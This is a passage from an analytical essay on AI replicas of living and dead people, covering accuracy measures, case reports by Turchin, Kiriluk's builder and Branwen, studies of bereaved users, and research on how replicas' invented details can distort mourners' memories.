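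The twin's normalized accuracy of 0.92 and a twenty-year correlation of .7 don't show that the twin is closer, because a program that gives everyone the same answer can score well on accuracy but can't produce a positive correlation. Park and colleagues' headline correlation of .86 for the Big Five isn't comparable either. It measures how well the best twins reproduced the pattern of five traits within each person, and twins given only age, gender, race and politics already reached .73.

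The two-week retest measures how consistent people are before they have had time to change much, not how they will answer decades later. To compare a twin's accuracy with the effect of twenty years of change, researchers would have to ask the same people the same questions twenty years apart, and none of these studies has that data. If people repeated a hypothetical 65% of their answers after twenty years, a twin that matched 72.8% of their current answers would be closer to them than their younger selves were.

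A twin made twenty years ago would also have both kinds of error. Suppose a developer had interviewed the writer at 25 and built a twin with a correlation of .61, and that the writer's traits then changed at a typical rate, giving a correlation of .7 between 25 and 45. If the twin's mistakes had nothing to do with the way the writer later changed, its correlation with the writer at 45 would be

$$0.61 \times 0.7 \approx 0.43$$

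It would have about a 64% chance of putting the writer on the correct side of the median for a trait. Even with both figures corrected for measurement error, the questionnaire the writer filled in at 25 would do better, at 75%, and it would have taken about ten minutes instead of two hours.

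## Replicas in use: case reports

Most people who build a replica judge it by talking to it and deciding whether they recognise the person, rather than by testing it against survey answers. Their reports cover things that the controlled tests leave out, such as humour, new ideas and the effects of long use. But the person who builds the replica often also chooses the questions and marks the answers.

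### Turchin's replica of himself

Alexey Turchin gave his advice on which facts to save in 2018, and six years later he tried it on himself. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, describe a replica of Turchin that runs on ordinary language models with very long prompts and no fine-tuning. The prompt starts with about 30 rules for playing a person. The replica's material comes in three files:

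- a facts file of about 300,000 tokens, with the most predictive facts about him first
- a long-term memory file of about 800,000 tokens, mostly his diaries from the past 15 years
- a style file of his chat messages

The model should take the main facts into account in every answer and look up a memory only when a question calls for it, roughly as people do. Some of the models he used accepted only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, so they had to work from a shortened facts file without the diaries.

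Turchin then corrected the replica in rounds, asking it both standard and random questions. He added facts when it got one wrong, and rules or samples of his style when it didn't sound like him. By summer 2024, he estimated that it got 70% of facts right, captured 20% of his manner, and had almost no good new ideas.

He could check the facts, at least against his own memory, but he knew which questions people usually ask and had already written down the answers. He thinks the files hold only about 1,000 of the 10,000 pages he could eventually write about himself, so the replica would probably do worse on questions he hadn't foreseen. To test its manner, he judged each answer as "me or not me", which soon became tiring, and showed samples to two friends. To test its ideas, he asked it for an interesting tweet. The results were mostly banal, and nobody responded to the ones he posted.

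His most convincing result comes from a small task with a known answer. A transcript of one of his old diaries gave a girlfriend's name as Tula instead of Lada. An ordinary language model left the mistake in, but the replica corrected it, clearly because of the record.

The replica also portrayed Turchin as ruder than he is and generated false, vulgar memories. He blames the model's stereotypes about people of his age and nationality. If he is right, this is another case of a model describing an average person instead of the individual. At other times, the replica's account of him seemed more perceptive than his own. It traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, to events in kindergarten. He had never thought of this but found it logical. It may still be false, because people can easily accept a neat explanation of their own past.

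The replica thinks it is 9 March 2024 and knows nothing that happened afterwards. Turchin has kept changing, partly because of the replica. "I am learning to think like a chatbot," he writes, and he warns that builders may pick up their replica's way of speaking. This makes progress hard to measure. If he scored its manner at 30% a year later, the replica might have improved, or he might have moved towards it. He could tell the difference by comparing its answers with messages he wrote before he started the project. (He doesn't claim that the replica is him. On "it will be me", he ranks the method near the bottom of all routes to immortality, above only cloning.)

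### A dead man's unfinished thesis

Replicas have become much more elaborate since then. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) describes a replica of a Russian scientist who died suddenly in September 2022. Its builder started in January 2026 with 2,000 pages of Kiriluk's private messages and 1,300 pages of his scientific publications. Kiriluk's mother added memories, recordings and photographs, bringing the record to about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. Kiriluk had never kept a diary, so the record contains little of his private thoughts.

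Besides answering questions, this replica restarts itself every half hour and considers what to do next. It also saves every conversation and updates its knowledge from them, which Turchin's does not. According to a description written by the software itself, an early version would agree that one of Kiriluk's articles had already come out, then say in later conversations that he should finish it.

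The builder says that the replica still often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD, and that someone has to correct its errors by hand every day. It may keep returning to the PhD because the record ends before the thesis was resolved. Had Kiriluk lived, he would probably have finished it or given it up by now, but nothing in the 4,000 pages could show which. The replica can form new memories, but they are of its own interactions, not of Kiriluk's life. As they accumulate, it may become more consistent but less like him.

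Sergey Kamenev, Kiriluk's closest friend, thought the replica captured Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their Christianity or their beliefs about consciousness. Those are objections to the whole idea of a replica, so they are poor evidence about likeness. Kamenev's praise is better evidence, but he presumably wanted the replica to work, since the project began after he dreamed that a replica of Kiriluk had called him. Kiriluk was dead, so nobody could correct the replica on private matters.

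### Branwen's complaint about newer models

Gwern Branwen has written far more than most people, yet he thinks language models have become worse at imitating him. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), he writes that GPT-3 seemed to understand "Gwern" better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. The newer model is about a hundred times bigger and far more intelligent, and it has access to millions more tokens of his writing. But he finds its attempts at his essays shallow and can scarcely bear to read their style.

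Branwen blames two things above all. The first is that companies take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, largely by rewarding answers that human raters like. GPT-3 could continue a page in almost anybody's voice, but a chatbot tends to fall back on one voice that offends as few people as possible. He adds that companies such as OpenAI deliberately stop their chatbots from imitating named authors, apparently for fear of copyright claims.

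The other cause is that the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, stay fixed while people use it. Branwen thinks that text in a prompt mostly helps a model use abilities it already has. If its training never covered a writer like him, he says, 100,000 tokens of his essays in the prompt won't supply what is missing. He can also spend an hour explaining a mistake, and the correction won't carry over to the next conversation.

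His remedy is a model that keeps learning from one living person:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict very varied text and has no fixed assistant personality.
2. Train it on everything the person has written, and keep training it on each new message. Mixing in a little older data stops it from forgetting its other skills.
3. Run several versions at once. If they disagree about what the person would say or want, ask the person.
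4. Train on the answer, so that nobody has to ask again.

The questions may matter more than the quantity of text, because a good question can bring out an opinion the person would never have written down. Branwen has had models study his essays and interviews and write questions for him. The questions repeatedly drew out more of his memories of high school, and he often needs a break after answering one.

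In summer 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, built on about a gigabyte of text, including more than a million of his chat messages. One of his tests is how well the model predicts recent comments that he has kept out of its training. If the model gave a probability of *p*₁ to the first word he actually wrote, *p*₂ to the second and so on, its average surprise over *N* words is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p_i$$

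A word counts as 3 bits if the model gave it a 1 in 8 chance, and as 2 bits if the model gave it a 1 in 4 chance. If training on Branwen's text lowered the average from 3 bits to 2, the model would typically give his words twice the probability it gave them before. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's taste, though a model could score well by learning his favourite topics and phrases without learning his views.

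No such measurement supports Branwen's claim about GPT-3. Any likeness was surprising in 2020, and he may expect more now. Park and colleagues' twins improved with a newer model, but choosing the answer a person would choose is a different skill from writing an essay they would put their name to. Branwen also has a reason to find current chatbots inadequate, because he has founded a startup to build the alternative.

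A replica that kept learning would solve one problem with Turchin's. If the writer gave up a view of marriage at 35, the replica would be updated that week. But Branwen hopes that his model will eventually write essays he can publish unchanged, and he plans to train it on answers he has approved. More and more of the text attributed to him would then come from the replica. Its predictions would improve partly because he had stopped writing the sentences it predicted poorly.

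### What mourners accept and reject

People have reasons to judge a replica of someone else generously, even though their own self-image isn't at stake. In a study at the University of Colorado Boulder, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026, *Designing Conversations with the Dead*) had 16 bereaved people talk to two chatbots for about 20 minutes each, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them. GPT-4 worked only from the mourner's short description of the person's character and way of talking. A researcher lightly edited the replies before passing them on.

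Most participants liked the experience, and the first-person version felt more real to them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?*, the chatbots sometimes made up facts, which didn't seem to spoil the conversations, but a wrong word could. One man's replica of his stepfather got the stepfather's background right but used a greeting he would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman's replica of her grandmother correctly called her "mija" but added other Spanish phrases that didn't fit. Another participant found the version that spoke *about* her grandmother the better likeness, because her grandmother used to talk at her instead of with her.

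*AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reported this study for Science News in July and emphasized emotional fit over accuracy. The finding is more worrying for a replica of the writer than for one of a grandmother. These mourners were strict about manner and lenient about facts, but someone who asks what the writer thought about rent control needs an accurate answer, even if the manner is off.

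The study also can't show how much of the likeness came from the descriptions. One participant was amazed when her chatbot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" Plenty of people would feel that this question was meant for them. The study compared two ways of speaking but didn't have anyone talk to a chatbot built from a stranger's description, so nobody knows how many of the 16 participants would have seen a likeness there too.

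### The scarf

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a replica for at least a month, and in some cases for two years. Most had made the replica themselves with a general chatbot. Seventeen used ByteDance's Doubao.

These users decided what went into the record. One woman gave her replica warm memories of her grandmother but left out anything that might shame the family. They also kept adjusting the result. A woman told her replica that her father had never talked to her that way. When a man's replica of his uncle forgot things, he attributed the software fault to his uncle's age and treated it as part of the likeness.

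The woman who had protected her family's reputation later showed the replica an old photograph. It replied that the day had been very windy and that it had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up. Her failure to remember doesn't settle the question, because people forget most moments like this. Nothing she had typed in could settle it either, and she could no longer ask her grandmother.

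The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward names this kind of harm in her November 2026 paper, *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026), she argues that a replica's mistakes can become part of how we remember someone, so that some of our picture of the person comes from the replica instead of from them. Ward accepts that memory is already unreliable, and that a brother's version of a family story can change ours. The difference is that a replica uses the same voice for what the person really said, for reasonable guesses and for invention.

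Ward compares this to a biography of someone the reader knows well. The familiar passages are right, so the reader trusts the new ones, but some of those are invented and nothing marks them. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that a mourner can check half of a replica's claims, and that 90% of those are right because she supplied the information. If 70% of all its claims are right, the share *x* of right answers among those she can't check is given by

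$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5x = 0.7$$

So *x* is 0.5. The replica seems to be right nine times out of ten, but only half of its statements that are new to her are correct.

In Ward's view, people who want comfort rather than information are also at risk, because a replica, unlike a photograph, generates new material whatever they want from it. But Ward thinks the danger depends on design. A replica could presumably mark which sentences come from the record, and some services avoid the problem by not generating anything. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes two such services, HereAfter AI and StoryFile, which answer questions by finding a suitable passage in what the person recorded while alive.

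There is still little evidence that replicas distort memory. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot slipped small errors into conversations. People formed more false memories and kept fewer correct ones, but the experiment did not involve the dead. Li and Lan interviewed one daughter who was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. Mourners have always done this without software, and the interviews can't show how much the replica contributed. A better study would record people's memories before they first use a replica and compare them with what they remember a year later.

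The effect may extend beyond facts. The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot* describes a woman who used to talk to her father in her head but no longer could after using a replica of him.

### Words for a courtroom

In May 2025 a court in Arizona watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. The video opened with a statement that it was made with AI. The simulated Pelkey told his killer that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that he believed in forgiveness.

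Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote these words, and software supplied his face and voice. The video couldn't answer questions, so it wasn't a replica in the sense used for the other cases, and how closely its opinions matched his depended on her judgment alone. She had not forgiven the killer and wanted the maximum sentence, which suggests that she tried to speak for her brother and not for herself. But she may have remembered him as more forgiving than he was, and he had never had to decide whether to forgive this man.

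The judge praised the video and said he had heard the forgiveness in it. He then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years, one year more than the prosecution had asked for. He could compare the face with photographs, but he had never met Pelkey and couldn't tell whether the forgiveness was Pelkey's. Wales could have given the same evidence in a written statement about what her brother would have wanted, but without his voice it would not have sounded like his testimony.

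### Who builds replicas and who reports on them

The publicly known cases are an unusual selection. Turchin and Sitelew list 25 replicas made since 2010, including Turchin's own. In 18 of them, by the list's own labels, the builder was copying themselves or a lover, relative or friend. Michelle Huang, for example, used her old diaries to build a chatbot of her younger self. She was the only person available to judge the likeness, but adults can remember their teenage thoughts very poorly. Of the 19 listed replicas that aren't open-source, 12 have disappeared or probably will when their creators die, so nobody will be able to test them again.

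People who dislike the idea of a replica are mostly missing from these reports. The Colorado study required volunteers willing to talk to an AI version of the dead person. Li and Lan recruited from social media groups about digital mourning and required at least a month's use, which excluded anyone who tried a replica once and hated it. Kiriluk's mother was the first parent to let the builder of his replica recreate a child. In Scientific American's account, too, the people who expect these systems to do a lot of good have often built one themselves.

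The mourners who remain then judge the replica wishfully. They excuse its lapses, correct whatever seems wrong, and may adjust their memories to match it. Experiments on moral change suggest that they may also overlook mistakes that make the person seem nicer. There is also an opposite bias, because someone who believes that no machine could be their father will find faults in any replica.

A builder could reduce these problems even when the original is dead. Kiriluk's builder had 2,000 pages of private messages and could have built the replica without 200 of them. Friends who had never seen those pages could then read a mixture of real and generated replies to the same messages and say which ones Kiriluk wrote. The rate at which they rejected his real replies would provide the kind of baseline that the Dennett test lacked.
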